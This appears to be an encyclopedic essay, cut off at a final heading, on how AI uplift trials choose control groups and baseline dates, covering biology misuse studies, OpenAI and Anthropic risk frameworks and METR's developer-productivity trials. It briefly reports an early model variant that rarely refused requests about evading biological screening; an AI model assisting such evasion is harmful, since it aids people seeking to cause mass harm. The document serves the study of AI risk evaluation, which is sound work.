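# Outdated human baselines and contaminated control groups in studies of AI uplift

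## How uplift studies compare people with and without AI

An uplift study measures how far access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers set all participants the same task, give only some of them access to the AI, and compare the results. Such studies now cover biology, cybersecurity, programming, legal work and political persuasion. Most test large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many examine misuse by testing whether a chatbot could enable someone without the relevant training to carry out a dangerous task, such as making a virus.

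Institutions use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these trials, researchers at the US policy institute RAND count any gain in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word for help to people who want to do harm, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, without human participants. The word also suggests a gain, although some studies find no gain and a few find a loss. It is therefore most useful to define uplift neutrally, as the change in people's performance, up or down, that access to an AI system causes, measured against a stated comparison.

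### The basic design

An uplift study starts with a rule about who may take part. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon tested whether a model helped non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The rule set a minimum and a maximum level of training. Participants in the biology part needed at least one completed college course in microbiology or a related subject, and could be partway through a biology degree but could not have finished one.

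Researchers then assign the AI at random. People who choose to use a chatbot probably differ from people who avoid it in motivation or general computer skill, so a survey comparing users with non-users would mix those differences with the effect of the AI. Random assignment spreads them across both groups, apart from chance imbalances, which shrink as the groups grow.

The control group gets the ordinary alternative to AI, which in most misuse studies is an internet search engine, and the researchers have to make sure it gets nothing more. The treatment group gets the AI and usually everything the control group has. Both groups do the task, and graders score the answers without knowing which group produced them. In the Amazon study, specialists rated the accuracy and completeness of each step of a plan on eleven-point scales and estimated the chance that the step would succeed.

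One person can serve in both groups at different times. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten people from non-science backgrounds alternate between tasks with LLMs and tasks without them, which removes differences between individuals from the comparison. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon instead used three groups. The first planned without the model on one day and revised its plans with the model the next, the second only planned without it, and the third planned with it from the start. Comparing the third group's plans with all the unaided plans gives the model's effect on writing a plan from scratch. Gupta and colleagues also compared the first group's two days to measure how much the model helped people improve an existing plan. This second comparison is less reliable because nobody revised a plan without the model, so it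 cannot separate the model's help from the benefit of another day's work.

### Difference and ratio

Suppose that 100 people work with an AI and 100 without it, and that 15 of the first group and 10 of the second complete the task. Write p1 for the success rate in the treatment group and p0 for the rate in the control group. There are two usual measures of uplift:

- the difference, p1 − p0 = 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, or five extra successes for every hundred people;
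- the ratio, p1 / p0 = 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5, or one and a half times as many successes.

The difference between two success rates and their ratio can leave very different impressions. A rise from 1% to 6% and a rise from 60% to 65% are both differences of five points, but the first is a sixfold increase and the second an increase of about 8%. A reader who sees only the ratio cannot tell whether success was rare or common. When success rates are low, a few people's results can also change both measures substantially. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices, in which four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. The difference is −1.4 points and the ratio is 0.79.

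Some studies report an odds ratio, which readers easily mistake for the plain ratio. Odds are successes divided by failures. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% for controls and a little over 17% for novices with LLMs, so the plain ratio is nearer 3.4. When the outcome is a grade rather than a success or failure, researchers normally report the difference between the two groups' average scores.

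Both measures depend on p0 as much as on p1. If two more control participants in the example succeed because they quietly consulted a chatbot, p0 rises to 0.12, the difference falls to three points and the ratio falls to 1.25, even though the AI is as useful as before.

### Control groups and human baselines

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between "control" and "baseline", which people often use interchangeably. A control group is part of the study. The same researchers recruit it and give it the same tasks as the treatment group, and comparing the two groups identifies the AI's causal effect. A baseline is a reference point that helps readers judge the size of a result or compare results across studies and years. A human baseline is a baseline based on what people can do, and it often comes from an earlier, separate study.

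The study by Zhang and colleagues has both a control group and an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions about laboratory work with viruses, novices with internet search alone scored 0.051 on average, novices with LLMs scored 0.277, and expert virologists without LLMs scored 0.222. The gap of 0.226 between the two novice groups is an estimate of uplift. The novices with LLMs also outscored the experts by 0.055. That result is striking and informative, but the gap reflects differences in people and conditions as well as the AI, because the experts worked under their own rules, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any resource except LLMs and colleagues.

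For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a reporting standard for AI developers' own evaluations, asks developers who cite a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the tests given to the humans and the AI. Without these details, an expert score is close to uninterpretable.

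### The first public biology studies

Early evidence on biological misuse came from demonstrations. Gupta and colleagues mention a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists worrying information, but without a control group, the exercise couldn't show what the students would have found with a search engine instead. Two studies published in early 2024 made that comparison.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of attackers. Twelve teams of three people, called red cells, worked on four scenarios, with three cells on each. The scenarios included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, and the other two had the internet plus one of two LLMs from the summer of 2023. The cells had seven weeks and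 up to 80 hours of work per person to write an attack plan. They could use only English-language sources, and not the dark web or printed material. Eight experts scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale, and Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into one measure of viability.

Plans from cells with an LLM averaged 3.30 and plans from internet-only cells 3.52, a difference of −0.22. The p-value was 0.64, so chance alone would often produce a gap of that size even if the LLMs made no difference. However, the control group had only four teams, and one spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. Mouton and colleagues calculated that their exercise could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 would have taken roughly ten times as many teams. Three extra teams with other backgrounds also took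 part. One of them, a group of LLM specialists who got most of their biology from published papers, wrote the best of all 15 plans. Team composition seems to have mattered more than access to a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial with individuals: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and its model GPT-4. Participants worked on five research tasks, from choosing an agent to releasing it, in a supervised session of up to five hours. On a ten-point accuracy scale, access to GPT-4 added 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons,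 although, according to a footnote, the accuracy result would have been significant if assessed alone without the correction. The experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard one, so the difference in gains does not show that experts benefit more from the same tool.

OpenAI's rules for the control group were strict for their time. Participants could use databases, articles, search engines and their own knowledge. They would be disqualified for using any generative AI, including two search products that OpenAI named, Bard and Google's Search Generative Experience. The organisers took away the experts' phones, and a proctor watched their screens.

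Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that neither study was conclusive and that both were better read as guides to designing later studies. That seems right, given the small samples. The studies' control groups have also become outdated, which has little to do with sample size.

### What "internet only" means now

In early 2024, a researcher could ask participants to avoid a few named AI products and let them use a normal search engine. Google has since added AI to its search results. Pew Research Center found that 18% of the Google searches it studied in March 2025 produced an AI summary. The share was 53% for searches of ten words or more, and a participant with a hard biology question is likely to type a long, specific query. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports estimates from two analytics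 firms that put the overall share at 43% or 48% by July 2026. Pew and the firms sampled different searches, so the exact rise is uncertain, but one firm's own data show growth from about 15%.

Google has also added AI Mode, which answers queries like a chatbot. It began as an experiment for paying subscribers in March 2025 and opened to all US users that May, according to PPC Land's *Google I/O 2026 the search changes SEOs did not expect* (2026). Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports more than a billion monthly users for AI Mode and more than 2.5 billion for the AI summaries.

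OpenAI's 2024 rule, applied literally today, could disqualify participants for reading the AI summary at the top of an ordinary search results page. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control participants to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out these summaries. The label "internet only" can therefore refer to quite different sets of tools in different studies.

### Three ways the comparison fails

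The people who run these studies recognise the problem. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 researchers and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants, and six of the studies were on biology. Three were not going to be published, for commercial or security reasons, so a literature review could not have included them. The interviews cannot be used to measure how often each problem occurs, because the sample was small, was recruited largely through referrals and included only one person from an AI company.

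The interviewees described difficulty choosing control conditions, keeping AI away from the control group, and comparing results over time. Paskov and colleagues judge that other fields have faced the first two problems before, but that the standard remedies are not enough once AI is part of everyday tools. One interviewee contrasted this with medicine, where patients in the control group usually cannot get the drug. Paskov and colleagues consider comparison over time a more familiar problem, which AI makes worse mainly because it changes quickly.

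Participants in the control group may use AI themselves, either knowingly or through AI-generated search summaries (contamination), or they may pick up advice from people who have it (spillover). If the AI helps at all, the control group then does better than it would have without AI, so the measured uplift is smaller.

The same recruitment rule can also yield different sorts of participants over time. Around half of the students in OpenAI's study already used LLMs every day outside the experiment, while very few of the experts did. A novice recruited now may have years of practice with chatbots and little recent practice at working without one.

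Researchers can also reuse an old human score, comparing a new model with people tested years earlier, who had different tools and habits. Paskov and colleagues warn that such a comparison may no longer reflect realistic conditions. Updating the baseline over time carries a separate risk, which one interviewee compared to the boiling frog. If the baseline shifts a little with each study, every new model looks like a small step, and a large total change in capability can go unnoticed.

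These errors matter because developers use the figures to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it, often by comparing them with risk thresholds set in advance. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to the company's decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety level in 2025. Amazon's study, which confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, informed the company's decisions on mitigation and deployment. A wrong figure can lead a developer to restrict a harmless model needlessly or release a dangerous one. OpenAI argued in 2024 that, for this kind of test, missing a danger is potentially much worse than raising a false alarm. A control group with access to AI makes a missed danger more likely.

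## Choosing the comparison that fits the decision

Suppose a developer is about to release a new model, and 30% of novices who use it can complete some dangerous task. With the tools of 2021, 5% of novices would have managed it, and with today's free chatbots, 25% do. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points (a ratio of 6) over the 2021 tools and 5 points (a ratio of 1.2) over the free chatbots. Both figures are correct, but a safety team might insist on strict safeguards if it saw only the first, or conclude that the release hardly matters if it saw only the second.

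An uplift figure therefore has no meaning until someone says what the people without the model were using.

### Four possible comparisons

Comparing the new model with no AI isolates what AI contributes, which suits a researcher who wants to know whether chatbots help with laboratory work in general. But the comparison is increasingly artificial, because control participants have to work without AI and many of them no longer work that way. "No AI" also doesn't specify what else participants may use. Even without a chatbot, people today have papers, databases and videos that nobody had in 2021.

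Setting a past year as the reference date removes, in principle, the ambiguity in "without AI". If a rule defines the term as using the tools of 2021, the definition stays the same in 2030, and the uplift of each new model includes everything that earlier models contributed.

Researchers can instead let the control group use whatever people ordinarily use now, which for some will include a free chatbot. This comparison measures how much a release would change what people achieve, at least in the short run, but the result will change as people's habits do.

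The best model that anyone can get for free is the hardest comparison for a new model to beat. This comparison makes sense if the worry is a determined attacker, who will look for the best tool available rather than the most familiar one.

The table below adds two more invented rates to the example. The rate is 7% for people who work today without AI and 16% for people who use their ordinary tools, assuming half of the second group use a free chatbot.

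| What people have without the new model | Success rate | Uplift, difference | Uplift, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 5% | 25 points | 6.0 |
| Today's tools, no AI | 7% | 23 points | 4.3 |
| Whatever they ordinarily use today | 16% | 14 points | 1.9 |
| The best free model | 25% | 5 points | 1.2 |

### The dates that companies use

AI developers have had to choose among these comparisons in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they set out what capabilities would make them add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of the three areas that the company tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. (OpenAI dropped persuasion in the same revision.)

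A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with basic technical training in a relevant field. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so this is close to a comparison with no AI, except that the other tools must also have been available in 2021.

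OpenAI also uses 2021 in its test for whether to track a risk at all. The risk has to be "net new", meaning that nobody without frontier AI could currently cause the harm at that scale or cost using "existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)". The year is an example here, as the "e.g." shows, but it is part of the definition in the biology threshold.

OpenAI chose a later baseline date for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every researcher at the company a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". One sign of the Critical level is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024.

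The cybersecurity threshold doesn't give a baseline date. A model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up cyber operations, and "existing" could mean when OpenAI wrote the document or when it tests the model. The two readings differ once an earlier model has removed some of the bottlenecks. A few of the thresholds don't require a comparison with what people could do in 2021 or at any other time. For example, a model can reach Critical in biology by completing the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

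OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, repeats the biology wording, including the 2021 date, as the second of three risk tiers. The first tier covers models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". That comparison has no date, so the baseline changes as search engines add AI. The model in the example might offer minimal advantage over a 2026 search engine and a great deal over the tools of 2021, so it would fit both tiers. Presumably the higher tier then governs, but it would be better if OpenAI dated both comparisons.

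The wording may not last. In the governance document it published in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). System card excerpts in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* show that OpenAI was still rating new models against the High and Critical levels in November.

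Anthropic uses a different date for a different threat. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would "otherwise" require one of the few hundred leading specialists in the world. A footnote gives "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" as an example of what "otherwise" means.

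That comparison differs from OpenAI's mainly in how it treats help from earlier models, and less in the two-year gap. A world with the best models of 2023 includes GPT-4, so any help GPT-4 could give is part of the baseline, whereas OpenAI's wording counts that help as uplift. Two companies' models that have both "crossed the biology threshold" may therefore provide quite different amounts of help, even apart from the difference between novices and well-funded teams.

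Anthropic's threshold for known weapons doesn't set a date for its baseline. It applies to models that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, but the policy doesn't specify what that help is compared with. For the automation of AI research, Anthropic defines the baseline by a condition instead of a year. One of the two ways to cross that threshold is for AI progress to run at double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate (over at least three model generations) it has seen without significant contributions from AI. This baseline doesn't go out of date, but someone has to decide which generations were developed without significant help from AI.

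### Anthropic's acquisition trial

In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial that shows what happens to a reference date when people do the task. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, summarises the design. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed. Anthropic contracted the participants through SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

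Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. With groups this small, one person can noticeably shift the result. If one member of a group of eight scores 40 points higher, the average rises by 5 points.

Anthropic intended to compare Opus 4 with 2023-level online resources. In practice, the control group had basic internet access without Claude. That is a reasonable stand-in, but both the web pages and the participants were from 2025. If newer web material raised the control group's scores by 20% over what 2023 resources would have allowed, the uplift of Opus 4 against the intended reference would be 2.53 × 1.2, or about 3.0. If the control participants had become worse at working without AI, 2.53 would instead overstate the uplift. We can't tell from the trial which effect was larger.

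If both models had the same control group, participants using Opus 4 scored about 1.5 times as high as those using Sonnet 4 (2.53 / 1.70). That ratio is the relevant one for deciding whether to release Opus 4 when an unguarded Sonnet 4 is already available, while the 2.53 shows how much Claude improved novices' scores over having no Claude at all.

### How small steps add up

In the boiling-frog problem, the baseline gradually rises and hides the total change. Suppose a developer's rule requires strict safeguards at an uplift of 15 points, and six successive models each add 5 points to novices' success rate.

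| Model | Success rate | Gain over previous model | Ratio to previous model | Gain over 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2021 tools) | 5% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 10% | 5 points | 2.00 | 5 points |
| 2 | 15% | 5 points | 1.50 | 10 points |
| 3 | 20% | 5 points | 1.33 | 15 points |
| 4 | 25% | 5 points | 1.25 | 20 points |
| 5 | 30% | 5 points | 1.20 | 25 points |
| 6 | 35% | 5 points | 1.17 | 30 points |

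A developer that compares each model with its predecessor never applies the rule, while one that compares each model with the 2021 baseline applies it at the third model. By the sixth, the total uplift is twice the threshold. If 1,000 people attempt the task, the sixth model adds 50 successes, as many as the first. Ratios make the problem harder to see, because each model's success rate divided by its predecessor's falls from 2.00 to 1.17, so progress seems to be slowing.

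Small differences are also harder to detect statistically. By the standard formula, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs about 1,250 people in each group to tell a success rate of 30% from one of 25%. It needs only about 35 in each group to tell 30% from 5%. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in all. Six trials of that size, each comparing a model with the one before, could all find no significant difference even as the success rate rose sevenfold.

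Adding the differences measured at each step, or multiplying the ratios, recovers the total in principle, but the errors also accumulate. Suppose each of the six comparisons has a standard error of 4 points, which takes roughly 200 people per group. If the studies are independent, the standard error of the sum is 4 × √6, or 9.8 points, and the estimated total is 30 points give or take about 19. A direct comparison of the first and last rows, with groups of the same size, would give 30 points give or take about 7.

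Comparisons between releases are nonetheless common, partly because they fit the release schedule. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later, far too soon for an exercise like RAND's. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as still highly capable on the organisation's biology benchmarks, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. These are benchmark results, not results from an uplift trial, but the high capability and the lack of a distinct step up correspond to the last two columns of the table. The high capability is the more important of the two findings.

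Companies' rules about when to reassess a model can also miss small improvements. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release, but lists incremental updates among the covered cases only where they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". As a backstop, the framework also covers any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If the company analyses every small improvement, that comparison point moves up each time. Its regular risk reports offer better protection because they come out every three to six months, however small the latest improvement was. They cover all of its publicly deployed models and must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards.

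### What a fixed date can and cannot measure

All this favours a fixed reference date. Measuring from a fixed date includes accumulated uplift, and the baseline does not change when a competitor releases something or the public takes up a new habit. Readers can also compare a result from 2025 with one from 2028, provided that both studies measured against the same baseline.

That proviso is hard to meet, because nobody can now recruit a 2021 population. OpenAI's wording specifies the date of the tools but not of the people, so the literal control group would be today's novices using the tools of 2021. Researchers could partly recreate those tools with archived papers and manuals. But they can't bring back that year's search engine, and switching off AI summaries in a current one removes only the most visible change. They also can't remove what participants have already learned from AI. A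 student who learned cell culture from a chatbot last year would still have that knowledge in the control group, even if the study restricted browser use.

Anthropic's comparison with the models of 2023 is easier to recreate in one respect, because anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model from that year (one the public could download) can still run it. Closed models from 2023 can be used only while their developers keep them running. But the threshold concerns whether a team with millions of dollars would need a world-leading specialist, and no one is likely to randomise enough such teams to find out.

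For these reasons, a fixed baseline date in a framework mainly serves as a standard for judgement. In its governance document, OpenAI describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is sensible when nobody can run the comparison, but it means that a "High" rating in biology is not a measured gain over 2021.

A fixed threshold also no longer distinguishes models once they have all passed it. In September 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and most cost-efficient model at the time, as High in biology. When even the cheapest model in a family passes, the threshold still shows that they all need safeguards, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether the next model needs stronger ones. For that, the developer can add a higher threshold, as OpenAI did with Critical, or measure what the next model adds.

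### Comparing a model with its rivals

Marginal risk analysis aims to measure what the next model adds. The argument for it is that if attackers can already get equivalent help elsewhere, withholding one more model protects few people and deprives its legitimate users of some benefit. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reasoning, which also supports marginal risk analysis, is that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

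The problem is that every developer can make this argument at the same time. Suppose two companies take turns releasing the six models in the earlier table. Each compares its new model with the other's latest, finds a 5-point difference, and decides that it has added little. Each is right about its own release, but together they have taken novices from 5% to 35%, and neither company's documents report the 30-point increase. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", and the dispute is over the word "unavoidably". A company can't prevent its rival's release, but the rival could have, and might have if it hadn't reasoned the same way.

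Both companies attach conditions to the marginal argument. If Anthropic relies partly on it to go ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. This commitment addresses the boiling-frog problem most directly because it covers the total risk as well as the increase.

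OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. On its own, the last condition would still let OpenAI's safeguards fall almost to the level of the least careful developer's. The capability threshold stays tied to 2021. OpenAI seems right to use a fixed comparison to decide whether a model is dangerous and to let a changing one influence how it responds.

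A marginal comparison can also mislead when researchers test the two models in different states. Companies usually test a new model with its refusals removed, to see what an attacker might eventually extract. If the control group has a rival's public model with its refusals intact, the measured gap includes the effect of those refusals. Researchers should test both models in the same state or say that they didn't. The state can affect the result more than the choice of model does. In its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio found little change in capability overall, so an early variant would have looked like a minor step if judged on capability alone. But without the system's external filters, that variant rarely refused requests about evading screening, whereas earlier models in the same condition had refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.

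### Measuring both in one trial

Researchers with a large enough budget can measure both total and marginal uplift by randomly assigning people to three groups: one without AI, one with the best free model, and one with the new model. In the running example, the three success rates would be 7%, 25% and 30%. Total uplift would then be 23 points and marginal uplift 5 points, and the 18-point difference is what free models had already contributed. All three groups come from the same population in the same month, so no one has to guess how people have changed since an earlier study. The group without AI still consists of today's people rather than people from 2021, and careful researchers would describe it that way.

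The three groups need not be the same size. About 40 people per group are enough to detect the total effect, but detecting the marginal effect takes more than a thousand per group, and few biology studies will ever recruit that many. A smaller trial can still put an upper limit on the marginal effect, and it should report that limit, not just the lack of a significant difference. With 100 people in each of the two AI groups, an observed gap of 5 points would be compatible with a true effect between a loss of about 7 points and a gain of about 17. If the developer's threshold is 15 points, this trial has not shown that the new model stays below it, even on the marginal comparison, which is the more lenient of the two.

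## Recruiting people who will work without AI, and what to do when they refuse

Any trial that measures total uplift needs people who agree to work without AI, and in some occupations they are becoming hard to find. The best-documented case is software development, where METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran two trials with open-source developers. In early 2025 the developers accepted a rule against AI on about half of their tasks. By the end of that year, enough of them were avoiding the rule that METR no longer trusted its result.

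### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, with about 1.1 million lines of code each. Every developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. If AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Otherwise, the developer could not use generative AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

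The outcome was the percentage change in completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

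This result came from particular developers using particular tools. Before the trial, 93% of them had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor most of them worked with during the trial. METR gave them a Cursor subscription and basic live training.

Some developers were already steering tasks away from the no-AI condition. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls not wanting to risk drawing "no AI" on tasks that felt important or daunting. The developer also left out large, open-ended work that was hard to define as a neat task, even though AI might have saved more time there. The developer thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

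### The follow-up

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, including agents that can write and test code with little supervision. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers, ten of them from the earlier trial, on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

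Both intervals include zero, so the true effect in either group could be zero. The +19% covers all sixteen original developers and the −18% only the ten who took part again, so the change may partly reflect who returned, not just half a year of progress in AI.

METR distrusts the figures mainly because developers were avoiding the no-AI condition. A growing share didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they had chosen themselves, so some stayed out of the trial. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

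Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the draw went against them, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition.

METR had meanwhile cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Based on interviews and surveys, it believes that developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, and that the lower pay contributed. That is plausible, but the pay and the tools changed together, so the trial cannot show how many refusals would have been prevented by keeping the pay at $150.

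### How selection distorts the estimate

Suppose AI cuts the time for 60% of a developer's tasks by 10% and the time for the other 40% by 60%, and that all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%. If the developer submits only the tasks with the small saving and withholds the rest, the trial will estimate a saving of 10%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it balances only the submitted tasks. In general, the estimate falls short by the share of tasks withheld multiplied by the difference in savings between withheld and submitted tasks, here 0.4 × (60 − 10) = 20 points.

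METR's figure of 30% to 50% is a share of developers, though, not tasks. If 40% of developers each withhold a quarter of their tasks, only 10% of all tasks are missing. With the same savings as before, the true average saving would be 15%, and the trial would still find 10%. METR thinks selection affected a minority of both developers and tasks, which limits the error. But the missing people are probably the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for a forecast.

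METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. This conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with. Developers in the early-2025 trial expected AI to save them a lot of time, but it slowed them down. They could still have ranked their tasks correctly while being too optimistic about all of them, and a gap as wide as two hours versus twenty is hard to dismiss as imagined. METR's conclusion seems likely to be right, but we can't tell from the trial how far the true speed-up exceeds the estimate.

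Unfinished tasks can bias the result more than withheld ones, because they are missing from only one condition. Suppose each condition has eight short tasks, which take 2 hours without AI and 1.8 with it, and two long tasks, which take 10 hours without AI and 4 with it. The average is 3.6 hours without AI and 2.24 with it, a saving of 38%. If developers abandon the two long tasks in the no-AI condition, the average there drops to 2 hours, and AI appears to slow people down by 12%. Comparing only tasks of similar expected length would remove the false slowdown, but it would leave only the short tasks, where AI saves 10%.

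Agents also made it harder to record time accurately. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. If someone supervises three agents for three hours and logs three hours for each agent's task, the trial counts nine hours of work instead of three. If each task would have taken two hours without AI, a real saving of 50% would appear as a slowdown of 50%.

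### Measuring productivity without an AI-free group

METR spent much of 2026 looking for alternatives to recruiting people to work without AI. Amy Deng (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of seven METR colleagues working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January. A language model estimated how long each piece of work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Deng divided that estimate by the time the colleague had spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

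Deng treats these ratios as soft upper bounds on each person's real gain. The model's time estimates were usually longer than human estimates in the 34 cases where Deng could compare them. People also use agents where they expect them to help, so transcripts leave out the rest of the day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. Some of the work would also never have been done without AI. Of eight finished pieces that one colleague reviewed, this was true of between three and four, which made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

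A survey costs less than a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. For the value of what they produced, the median estimates were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. These estimates may be unreliable, because only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed replied, and because developers in the early-2025 trial had overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that error, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey.

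Output counts are no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa also assumed that a line of code is as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

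METR also spent August to October 2026 studying AI use inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because an individual's speedup doesn't equal the company's. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

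METR's *Notes* list other attempts, including one that separates human from AI contributions in a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and another that looks for faster discovery in mathematics and cybersecurity. None of these methods requires anyone to work without AI, but they all replace the control group with a model's estimate, a worker's memory or a company's past.

### What "novice" means when people know AI

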